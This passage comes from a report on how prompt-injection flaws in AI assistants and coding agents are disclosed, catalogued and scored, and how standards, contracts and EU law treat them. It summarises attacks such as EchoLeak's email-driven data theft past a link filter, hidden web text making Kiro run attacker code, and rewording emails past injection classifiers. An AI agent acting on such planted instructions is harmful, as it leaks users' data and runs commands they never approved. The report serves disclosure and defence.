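A report should go to the vendor first if it identifies something the vendor can change, such as a route for data to leave the system or a missing approval step. If it contains only a new wording for a known attack, the researcher can publish the general method and send the exact text to model providers for training. Outsiders often cannot tell which safeguard failed, so keeping the report private for a short period is a sensible default in unclear cases. The vendor should then tell customers which attacks remain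 possible, even if its fix is only partial.

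## How flaws are recorded and scored in public

A vendor can announce a flaw on its own website, but a customer with hundreds of products cannot watch every site. The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, so that vendors, researchers and security software can refer to the same flaw. A scanner can then check a company's installed software against the catalogue and warn about vulnerable versions.

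Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must identify at least one affected product, describe the flaw and its type, and link to a public source with more information. It should also list the versions that fix the flaw. Customers can't judge how urgently to act from these details alone, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a July forum (CVE Program, 2026). They also need to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether attackers could reach it in the customers' own systems.

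### Who decides whether a record exists

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers. Many CNAs, including Amazon and OpenAI, are vendors that cover their own products. The current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign one, and that CNA is often the vendor. A vendor therefore usually decides first whether its own product has a vulnerability.

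If the flaw is public and the vendor refuses to assign it a CVE number or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root, which oversees a group of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must get another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute process, so publishing may be the quicker way to get a CVE record.

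This procedure already existed in April, when The Next Web reported that the vendors had assigned no CVE numbers for Comment and Control. It starts only when someone requests a number, which anyone could have done because the findings were public. If the request had been refused, the question would have gone to a Root.

The August rules added a requirement that a CNA offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that would restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A vendor that takes requests only under a confidentiality agreement could lose the first opportunity to assign the number.

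### Three cases under the rules

Most of the rules about what counts as a vulnerability use the word "should", which the CVE Program defines as a recommendation, so CNAs have some discretion. If a CNA makes a reasonable effort and still cannot decide whether a flaw qualifies, it should assign a number.

A researcher might reword an email so that it gets past an office assistant's injection classifier, but the assistant then does nothing harmful. Under rule 4.1.2, this should not count as a vulnerability because it has no security impact. Rule 4.1.6 adds that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count, and all current injection classifiers fit that description. Without this rule, every successful rewording could get its own number, and customers could do nothing about most of them.

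Rule 4.1.6 has exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific flaw in how a vendor implemented it. In EchoLeak, the classifier's failure to recognise a businesslike email would probably not have counted by itself. The link filter's failure to catch an alternative notation looks more like a specific flaw. Either way, a vendor should not use the rule to dismiss a report of data theft just because the attack began by getting past a filter. In October 2026, Amazon assigned CVE-2026-115415 to a flaw in Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt turn off the masking of secrets and expose passwords and keys.

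Now suppose the email makes a hosted assistant send a confidential file to a stranger. The leak is clearly a security impact, but the vendor can fix the flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA to decide solely by the type of technology, such as cloud or AI. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends public disclosure and a CVE number if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their risk. A customer may need to find out what leaked and tell its own clients, so this flaw should normally get a record. Microsoft assigned numbers to EchoLeak and CoSnitch, which both affected hosted products.

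OpenAI (2025) takes a narrower approach, assigning numbers mainly for software it distributes and generally not for problems on its servers. It could argue that this depends on whether users have to act rather than on the technology, but that would still overlook customers who need to assess their risk. Because OpenAI has announced its position in advance, a Root would have to decide on any publicly disclosed flaw that OpenAI declined to number on these grounds.

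The rules do not require anyone to contact affected customers. Their section on notification mainly covers vendors, other CNAs and the person who reported the flaw. Vendors that are CNAs must have a public place for their advisories, but customers have to check it themselves. If both companies are CNAs, a vendor that learns of a flaw in another company's component must notify that company and let it assign a CVE ID first. The rules do not specify whether a language model counts as such a component. If it does, some application vendors would have to forward reports to model providers.

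An unsafe default in a coding agent is the easiest of the three cases. Kiro IDE, a coding agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, stored a login token in a file that other users of the same computer could read. AWS's *CVE-2026-11931* (2026) attributes this to incorrect default permissions. Version 0.11.133 corrected them. Rule 4.1.3 covers such defaults, especially if they are surprising or directly exploitable.

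A CNA may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic would probably have struggled to use this exception for its code-review agent, because the company added security advice to the documentation only after Guan's report.

When several products share a flaw, the number of records depends on the cause. Products that share vulnerable code share one record. If the products instead use another product's functionality or specification, each vulnerable product gets its own record if there was a secure way to use it, and they share one if there wasn't. In the dispute over the Model Context Protocol, the separate records for individual products fit Anthropic's view that developers could have used the protocol safely. A single record would have fit OX Security's view better.

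### Why so few records mention prompt injection

A CVE record should also classify the flaw using the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, which has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since version 4.16. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, reproduces the entry in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions.

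In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 records with this label. By comparison, VulnCheck, a single CNA, had published 10,299 records of all kinds in the previous 180 days.

At least one of the 32 records seems to be misfiled. It describes how the IBM i operating system could run a user's code with administrator privileges because of how it calls a library, and it does not mention a language model. A Johnson Controls record about an installer also looks misfiled. Both companies probably meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for code in unsafe places.

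Despite these errors, the count greatly understates the problem. Vendors may file injections under other categories, and the guidance for CWE-1427 suggests that indirect injection might need a different category. Cisco describes two possible alternatives, CWE-1426 for failing to check a model's output and CWE-77 for command injection. VulnCheck still used CWE-1427 for two recent flaws that it called indirect prompt injection.

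Some flaws are fixed without getting a CVE number. Aviatrix reports that researchers found in July 2026 that hidden text on a web page could make AWS's Kiro rewrite its own settings and run an attacker's code. AWS fixed the flaw, but it had no CVE number when Aviatrix wrote. A month earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) had covered a similar flaw that let crafted instructions make Kiro write to files that run automatically. The rules let a CNA reuse a number when an earlier fix was incomplete, which might explain why the July flaw got no number of its own, but a customer searching for that flaw would still not find it.

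The catalogue also leaves out products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in an assistant that a bank built for its own staff would not appear. Some records exist only because someone outside the vendor took an interest. Of eight recent CWE-1427 records that concern language models, Amazon assigned two for its own products, and organisations other than the vendor assigned the other six.

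Counts based on other definitions differ widely. Fluency Security found only four AI-related CVE records for 2024, all for prompt injection. Shifat and colleagues counted more broadly and found 295, using GitHub notices from roughly the following year. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study of records from 2021 to 2025, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to separate attacks on AI from supply-chain flaws and unrelated records.

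### The Kiro Web record

Amazon's record for CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November 2026, shows what a customer can learn from a CVE entry. The flaw was in Kiro Web, which gives each subscriber a hosted environment for writing code. If the agent repeated an attacker's crafted content to the user, Kiro Web could run the attacker's commands in that environment. Amazon attributes the flaw to unsafe handling of mixed data and markup, and classifies it under both command injection and CWE-1427.

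Amazon also lists models that expose the flaw, including DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5, and Qwen3-coder-next. The list helps customers work out whether their teams were at risk between 18 May and 30 October, the dates Amazon gives for the affected versions. Other vendors that use these models could also test their products for the same problem.

Amazon says it has addressed the flaw and customers need to do nothing, though they might still want to look for unexpected commands from the months before the fix. The US agency CISA marked exploitation as "none", but this is weak reassurance because it did so only about 80 minutes after Amazon published the record. Kiro Web also appears to exist only as a hosted service, yet the record lacks the tag that the rules require for such products.

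Amazon scored the flaw at 8.8 on version 3.1 of CVSS and 7.5 on version 4.0. Both scores are in the "high" band, which *Narratives Mislead* (2026) gives as 7.0 to 8.9. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw like this is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87. The value 0.56 stands for a high loss of confidentiality, and integrity and availability have the same value here.
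- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84. The four factors after 8.22 mean that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no account and requires a user to do something.

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. Version 4.0 adds an Attack Requirements metric, which Amazon set to "present", presumably because the attack depends on particular models. Amazon also recorded that the user must take an active part. A flaw in another agent, LangAlpha, has the same version 3.1 ratings but scores 8.7 on version 4.0, because VulnCheck recorded no attack requirements and only passive involvement by the user. The gap between Amazon's two scores therefore comes from differences between the scales.

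### What the scores leave out

Neither version has a field for how often an attack succeeds. In version 3.1, the nearest metric is Attack Complexity, which can only be low or high. Rating it high instead of low would reduce Kiro Web's score from 8.8 to 7.5. An injection that works 90% of the time and one that works 1% of the time could get the same score, or scores 1.3 points apart, depending on how the scorer interprets "complexity".

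The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) interprets attack complexity narrowly. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), an analyst changed one flaw's complexity from high to low because the attack did not depend on precise timing, a secret or intercepting traffic. By that standard, an injection that fails nine times in ten would still have low complexity. CVSS v4.0 is somewhat better because its Attack Requirements metric can cover attacks that someone has to launch several times, as Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains, but this metric also has only two values.

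A low success rate should not always reduce a flaw's severity score. Even a 1% rate is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly without anyone noticing. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as a worst case. The rate matters more if each attempt needs a different employee to open a link. A record would be more useful if it gave the number of attempts and successes, the date and the model version alongside the score.

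FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, lets customers adjust the base score for known threats and their own setup. An employer that has restricted its assistant's access to files could therefore lower the score. It would still have to get the attack's success rate from the vendor or run its own tests.

Scores for language model flaws can also be hard to reconcile with their descriptions, even when the same CNA assigns them. VulnCheck scored all three of these:

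| Product | What the attacker can do | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangAlpha | Run commands and steal secrets by planting text on a web page | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| OpsTree REMS | Read the system prompt by asking the chat assistant | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Vikunja | Make a developer's coding agent change code or run commands by editing a project title or task | 3.7 | 2.1 |

An attacker needs permission to edit the project to exploit the Vikunja flaw, which justifies a lower score than LangAlpha's. It is less clear why possible command execution on a developer's computer should score below a leaked system prompt. VulnCheck rated Vikunja's attack complexity as high and its effects as low, even though a coding agent that runs an attacker's commands could do serious damage.

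*SkillVetBench* (2026) studied malicious skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions or tools, and found low average CVSS 4.0 scores of 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure. The paper argues that such scoring misses thefts carried out through instructions, but its own assessments came from a language model, so the disagreement does not prove that CVSS was wrong. *Narratives Mislead* tested language models on 240 bug bounty reports with scores that vendors had validated, and found that the models make consistent errors when they assign CVSS scores.

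OWASP is developing a separate scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists autonomy, tool use and non-determinism (the same input can produce different results) among its factors. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 in March. These factors describe the agent more fully than CVSS does, but a customer who knows that an agent is unpredictable still doesn't know how often a particular attack works.

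### Whether a model can have a CVE record

The CVE Program set up an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. The playbook's subjects include prompt injection and flaws that arise when software loads a model file, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025). The group emphasised that most problems lie in applications rather than in models. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance and for case studies of past decisions.

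NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a stronger version of this argument. It compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack, which works as designed while the application is at fault for passing on unsafe commands. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help users fix it, and it thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Its main exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, since users can identify and replace that model.

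This is a sensible way to avoid a record for every model that an attacker can mislead. But NVIDIA's comparison with SQL has the flaw David C identified, because an application cannot reliably separate instructions from data before passing them to a model. Some weaknesses also vary greatly between models, as the Kiro Web record shows. Amazon's approach is a good compromise because the record belongs to the application, which Amazon could fix, but also names the models involved.

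The CVE Program is also receiving far more reports of ordinary flaws found with AI. Some participants in the July forum described at least a tenfold increase in reports, with many duplicates and false alarms, and backlogs in publishing records. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other firms' products, unless the product's vendor is itself a CNA. The trial might speed up some records, but it does not address whether a successful prompt injection should get a CVE record.

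### Other registers

A missing CVE record can make risk harder to assess. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) estimated the severity of attacks on a healthcare system that used a language model. When no matching record existed, the researchers adapted ratings from similar flaws.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a dedicated database for AI vulnerabilities, with fields for the model, severity and mitigation. Such a database could hold problems that don't fit the CVE definition, such as a model's tendency to repeat training data. It could also record success rates for each model version. The existing AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies AI failures by the development stage at which they occur.

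Incident databases record harm that has already happened, so they reveal little about flaws that nobody has exploited or thefts that nobody has noticed. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found only one malicious incident in the AI Incident Database that clearly matched the kinds of attack that adversarial machine learning researchers study, and it involved poisoned training data.

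FLARE-AI, the reporting form described earlier, can send the same report to several databases. This would make a separate AI database easier to fill, but customers' scanners already use CVE numbers and may not check anywhere else. A flaw that a vendor can fix in its product should therefore have a CVE record even if an AI database also lists it. A separate database is more useful for model weaknesses that affect many products and that no single software update can remove.

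## Security standards and purchasing terms

A CVE record helps a customer only after someone has found a flaw. Before buying an assistant, a company can ask which security standards the vendor follows and write its own requirements into the contract. The main standards require very different things, so a vendor can truthfully cite several even if nobody has ever tested its product by attacking it.

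### Lists of risks

The best-known standard for language model products, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, was published on 3 August 2026 and describes ten risks, with examples of attacks and possible remedies. Damianakis and Psounis note that OWASP has put prompt injection first in every edition since 2023. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the disclosure of sensitive information is second and excessive agency is third. Excessive agency means giving a model more access or independence than its task needs.

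OWASP kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition but changed the rank of eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Improper output handling, in which software uses a model's reply without checking it properly, fell to tenth. Buyers should not use this ranking to decide which risks to address first, because the image link in EchoLeak was a case of improper output handling, and a better check on such links would have stopped that theft.

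The evidence behind the ranking has improved. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had compared its experts' judgement with thousands of real-world incidents. In the announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said that the experts' judgement matched the incident data most clearly on excessive agency. The announcement does not define "incident". Publicly confirmed thefts through prompt injection are rare, so most of the incidents are probably something else.

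The OWASP Top 10 imposes no duties, and OWASP does not certify products against it. A vendor that advertises "coverage" of the list may have run a single test for each risk. Naming the list also does not show what the vendor tested, because OWASP, NIST and MITRE each classify attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that the three organizations' lists share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. OWASP's new edition includes a guide matching its categories to the others.

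OWASP has also published a separate list for agents and taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on an agent while it runs. Enforced limits would be more useful to a buyer than another list if the vendor can show them working in its own product.

### Managing risk and certifying the manager

NIST's main document on the subject, the *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A vendor that follows it should identify outside mail as a source of risk, measure that risk and decide what to do about it, but the framework does not set an acceptable level of risk.

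NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more concrete. It includes least privilege and limits on where information may flow, which both apply directly to the theft of data by email. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would select and adapt these controls for AI, with separate versions for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. An overlay could give buyers a more precise checklist than the framework does.

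ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To meet it, a company must set a policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify this management system. The auditor checks whether the company follows its process, but does not have to test the AI systems themselves with attacks such as malicious emails.

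Such a certificate is still useful, because a company with no record of who is responsible for a risk will probably respond slowly when a researcher reports one. But a buyer should check that the certificate's scope covers the product on sale, and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen and its reasons for leaving any out.

### The ETSI standard

The European standards body ETSI published a security standard for AI in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Vendors can follow it voluntarily, and a contract can make it binding.

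ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) addresses the product more directly than the other three documents do. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Vendors shall test their systems as part of a security assessment before release, grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and publish a policy for reporting flaws. They should use independent testers and share the results with the companies that deploy the system.

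The requirement to disclose unresolved threats suits prompt injection particularly well. If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it shall tell the companies that operate the system, and they shall tell their users. The notice should describe the risk and recommend what to do about it. A vendor that considers injection a known limitation would therefore have to disclose it. Anthropic added security advice for its code-review agent only after Guan's report. If the company already knew of the risk, that advice would have been late by this standard.

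The four documents would have asked for different things from the vendor of an assistant that reads outside mail and can load outside links:

| Standard | What the vendor would have had to do | What would have remained open |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | Nothing, though it offers advice on injection, excessive access and unchecked output | Whether the vendor took the advice |
| NIST framework | Identify the risk from outside mail, measure it and choose a response, if the vendor had adopted the framework | How much risk is acceptable |
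| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess and document the risk, make someone responsible for it and audit the process | Whether an email could still steal data |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Test the assistant, limit its permissions and disclose any threat it could not resolve | Which attacks to try, and how often |

Microsoft could have met the ETSI standard and still missed the weakness in its link filter that EchoLeak exposed. The standard does not mention links or images, set a maximum attack success rate, or give a deadline for repairs. It requires security updates only "where possible", but developers must also have plans for reducing risk when no update is available. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformance. A buyer could ask for such an assessment and for the list of attacks the assessor tried.

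The standard's definitions also leave unclear who must keep logs for hosted products. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, so the term covers both OpenAI and Microsoft. "System operators" deploy the system in their own infrastructure or provide that service to others. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, both Microsoft and the employer could be operators. The standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but the employer can't log a request that leaves from Microsoft's servers. The contract needs to specify which records each will keep.

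### The US government's contract clause

Public buyers can turn such recommendations into conditions of sale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the US government, published drafts of a contract clause for language models in March and June 2026 and released the final text in the autumn. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, ahead of its official start on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

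The GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not cover a contractor's internal use of such tools. It overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

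The government may suspend use of the model at any time and may run automated assessments of it for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Resistance to attack is not named, but the last phrase is broad enough to include it. The larger problem is that the clause refers to assessments of the language model, while the link filter in EchoLeak and the automatic prompt in CoSnitch were in the software around it. An agency that wants to test the whole product by attacking it should get written permission to do so.

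A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. If a researcher privately reports a flaw and nobody is known to have exploited it, the contractor could argue that no violation has occurred. Microsoft might therefore have been free to say nothing about EchoLeak for the five months before its publication. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft would have required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, provide daily updates, and disclose every model they used.

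Contractors also have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its output worse. The contractor must therefore judge whether a new model is worse, but a model can improve overall while becoming more vulnerable to one attack. In the Nevan study, GPT-5.1 revealed a secret that the older GPT-5 had not. A duty to report every change of model would be easier to enforce and would let agencies decide which changes to test.

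In a 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, the White House budget office told agencies to prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. GSA's clause lets hosting, support and security companies see government data only as far as their work on the contract requires. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that could reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A log showing that an agency had suddenly begun asking about one foreign port might be an example, even if it contained no documents.

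The duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". But the main contractor only has to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and it can show compliance partly with their own attestations. A model provider's statement that its model is secure would be little evidence of how the model behaves with an agency's mail.

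British rules put less in the contract. A 2025 procurement note, PPN 017, offers public buyers optional questions about how suppliers use AI in preparing bids and delivering services. These help a buyer find out whether a service contains a language model, but not how well it resists attack. A buyer that wants to impose security duties on suppliers could require compliance with the ETSI standard in its tender, since that standard is based on the government's code.

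### What vendors already disclose

Buyers cannot get most of the evidence they need from vendors' websites. The AI Agent Index examined public information about 30 agents, 24 of them released or significantly updated in 2024 or 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

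The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that security incidents or concerns were public for only five of the 30 agents. The other 25 are not necessarily safer, because researchers may have tested them less or vendors may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

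The Index measures only what vendors publish, so a vendor that tests thoroughly but shares its results only under a confidentiality agreement would look the same as one that does no testing. Some disclosure has since improved, and OpenAI now publishes separate figures for indirect injection. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but figures for those models do not cover the software that other companies build around them.

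### Terms a buyer can ask for

A contract can fill some of these gaps. The following terms each answer a problem that has already occurred in a real product or test:

| Term | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| A right to test the product with the buyer's own settings and connectors | The vendor cannot test every customer's permissions |
| Attack success rates, with the number of attempts, date and model version | A claim to block 99% of attacks may come from an easy or outdated test |
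| Notice of silent fixes and model changes | A vendor can repair a hosted product, or make it more vulnerable, without customers knowing |
| A list of underlying models and connectors | Customers cannot tell whether a flaw found elsewhere affects them |
| Access to logs | The vendor may have the only evidence of a theft |
| Deadlines for repair | Known flaws have stayed open for months |
| Uncapped liability for data loss | The loss may be many times the price of the product |

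Vendors can fairly object that a customer's attacks might disrupt other customers on the same servers. They can avoid this by providing a separate test environment, as long as it has the same filters and connectors as the real product. Reported attack success rates also help, because few customers have the resources to run thousands of attempts themselves, but buyers should ask what counted as a success and whether the attacker could adapt.

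Vendors should tell customers about a silent fix after making it, so that the notice does not help attackers. The notice should give the dates when the product was vulnerable, the data an attacker could have reached, and the signs to look for in the logs. The ETSI standard already requires operators to tell users about security updates and to announce a change of model before making it. Seven days' notice after the change, as in the GSA clause, would be too late for a customer that wanted to run its own test first.

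In its *Public Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to define "material change" according to risk. Vendors adjust their products constantly, and customers would soon ignore the notices if they received one for every adjustment. A contract could avoid most of this problem by requiring notice only for a short list of events, such as a new model, a new connector, a new company handling the data or a change to what the agent may do without approval. Microsoft's decision to enable OpenAI-operated models for eligible commercial customers would have required notice under such a contract.

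The chance that a list of models might reveal commercial plans is a weak reason for a vendor to withhold it when the customer's own data passes through those models. If a product switches between models automatically, the vendor can list every model the product might use. With such lists, a customer could have checked at once whether its other products used any of the models that Amazon named in the Kiro Web record.

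Logs need more detail than a chat history. To investigate a theft, a customer would want to know which documents the assistant retrieved, which tools it called and which outside addresses it contacted. Keeping logs for at least a year would be safer. CoSnitch stayed open for about eight months after the report, so a customer whose logs expired after 90 days could not have checked most of that period.

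GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted logs as government data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, speakers at a public meeting in July objected to the revised draft's treatment of logs and metadata. Vendors have legitimate uses for these records, including detecting attacks on several customers at once. That is a reason to let vendors keep a copy for security, but customers should still be able to read their own records.

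Vendors will find a repair deadline hard to accept if the repair means retraining a model, which an application vendor may not control. The contract can set separate deadlines for containing a flaw and for repairing it. For example, the vendor might have three days to turn off the affected feature or block the attack route, and 90 days to restore the feature safely.

Liability is the most expensive term. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for an assistant, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a leak costs the company $3 million, the vendor pays at most about 7% of the loss. But if the same flaw harms 1,000 such customers, they lose $3 billion in total while paying the vendor $200 million a year, so few vendors could afford unlimited liability. Customers may also have caused some of the loss by giving the assistant access to too many files.

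A buyer could settle for a separate, higher liability limit for data loss and unlimited liability if the vendor misses a deadline to fix a flaw it knows about. The vendor's exposure would stay predictable as long as it met those deadlines. A court might not enforce these limits.

GSA's clause limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. On a $2 million order, the limit is $500,000. This limit applies to the costs of removing the product, so it isn't a model for a term on losses caused by a leak.

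### Who can obtain these terms

Many vendors argue that they cannot accept such duties because another company controls the model. BSA, a software industry association, told GSA that companies providing a language model service would probably be unable to comply with the June draft. It wanted the clause to exempt them unless they built and ran a custom system for the government. This is a real difficulty for a small application vendor, which has little influence over OpenAI or Google. But an exemption would leave the customer with no one to hold to the terms, since its contract is usually with the application vendor. That vendor also chose the model and is better placed than the customer to demand information about it.

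The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the industry's view of how model developers and deployers should divide security work. Developers should keep improving their models' defences against injection, while deployers can isolate agents, restrict their access, monitor them and keep logs. This is good advice for a company that runs its own agent. A company that buys a hosted assistant can restrict the assistant's access to files but can't isolate it or inspect its traffic, so the vendor has to do this or give the customer the controls to do it.

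Vendors also prefer to sell everyone the same product on the same terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft departed from common commercial practice. Special terms raise costs, and some vendors may turn down contracts because of them. But common practice is a poor guide to what is reasonable here, because vendors wrote most of it before their products could read a stranger's email and act on it.

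The history of GSA's clause gives some idea of how much even a very large buyer can obtain. The March draft met strong opposition, and the June version added protection for trade secrets and a chance to correct problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections. After more than 75 comments, GSA narrowed subcontractors' duties and removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles".

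GSA conceded some points but not others. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows suspension at any time. The final clause also still takes priority over vendors' standard terms. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports relief among some earlier critics and continuing worries about how the clause would work in practice.

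Few private buyers have comparable power. A large bank or hospital group can probably negotiate for logs, repair deadlines and a higher liability limit, especially before it has moved its work onto the product. A small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without. It may get better terms by buying through a purchasing group or from a smaller vendor that needs the sale, although that vendor may have less money to pay for a loss.

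Some terms that a large buyer negotiates can also help the vendor's other customers. Once a vendor has prepared a list of models, a set of test results or a notice of a repair, sending it to more customers costs very little. Public buyers could insist that vendors publish this material instead of supplying it in confidence. Liability limits and the right to test don't extend to other customers in this way, because each extra customer adds to the vendor's costs. A small firm without those terms can still limit which files its assistant can open, without needing the vendor's agreement.

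## Legal duties to secure products and report exploited flaws

A law can give a small firm protections that it could not negotiate for itself. Since September 2026, the European Union has required vendors of some assistants to report flaws that attackers are using. The United States relies on older laws about personal data and on newer state laws about the most powerful models. These duties apply whether or not a customer has lost money, while liability law deals with the losses themselves.

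### Which assistants the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's main law on product security is the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. Microsoft is therefore responsible for Copilot even when another company's model generates the answer.

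The Act covers software that a user installs, but usually not a purely hosted service. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes guidance from July 2026 in which the European Commission excludes software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user". However, the Act can cover a vendor's servers when an installed product depends on them. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), processing counts as part of a product, regardless of whose computers run it, if it happens at a distance, the product needs it for at least one function, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed.

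For the kinds of product described earlier, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent installed on a developer's computer, such as Kiro IDE | Yes | The user runs the software |
| A browser extension, such as Claude for Chrome | Yes | The guidance includes browser extensions |
| A chatbot's phone app and the vendor's servers behind it | Yes | The app cannot answer without the servers |
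| A chatbot available only on a website | No | The user only visits it |
| A chatbot plugin that a shop runs on its own server | Yes, if the maker supplies it commercially | The shop receives and runs the software |

This boundary has little to do with risk, since a chatbot on a website can leak the same emails as one in a phone app. Most large vendors offer both, often using the same servers, so the Act could cover a flaw in those servers because of the app. It would not cover a small vendor that offers only a website.

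It is less clear how the Act treats a model that OpenAI runs for Microsoft. Schutzwerk explains that a third party's generic storage service is normally not part of the manufacturer's product, but the manufacturer must still assess the risk of depending on it. By analogy, Microsoft would have to assess the risk of depending on OpenAI's model, but the model might not be part of Microsoft's product.

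The Act leaves standalone cloud services to a separate directive, NIS2, which requires medium-sized and larger providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents.

### The reporting clock

Suppose a vendor sells an office assistant as a desktop program. On Monday 1 March 2027, a customer complains that a competitor has seen its confidential prices. At 15:00 on Tuesday, the vendor finds in its logs that the assistant read a stranger's email and then sent the prices to an outside address.

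The deadlines run from when the vendor becomes aware that someone has exploited the flaw. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. In this case, the vendor reaches that point on Tuesday afternoon, although it had to look into Monday's complaint without delay. The vendor blocks the route the data took on 8 March.

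| Deadline | What the vendor must send |
|---|---|
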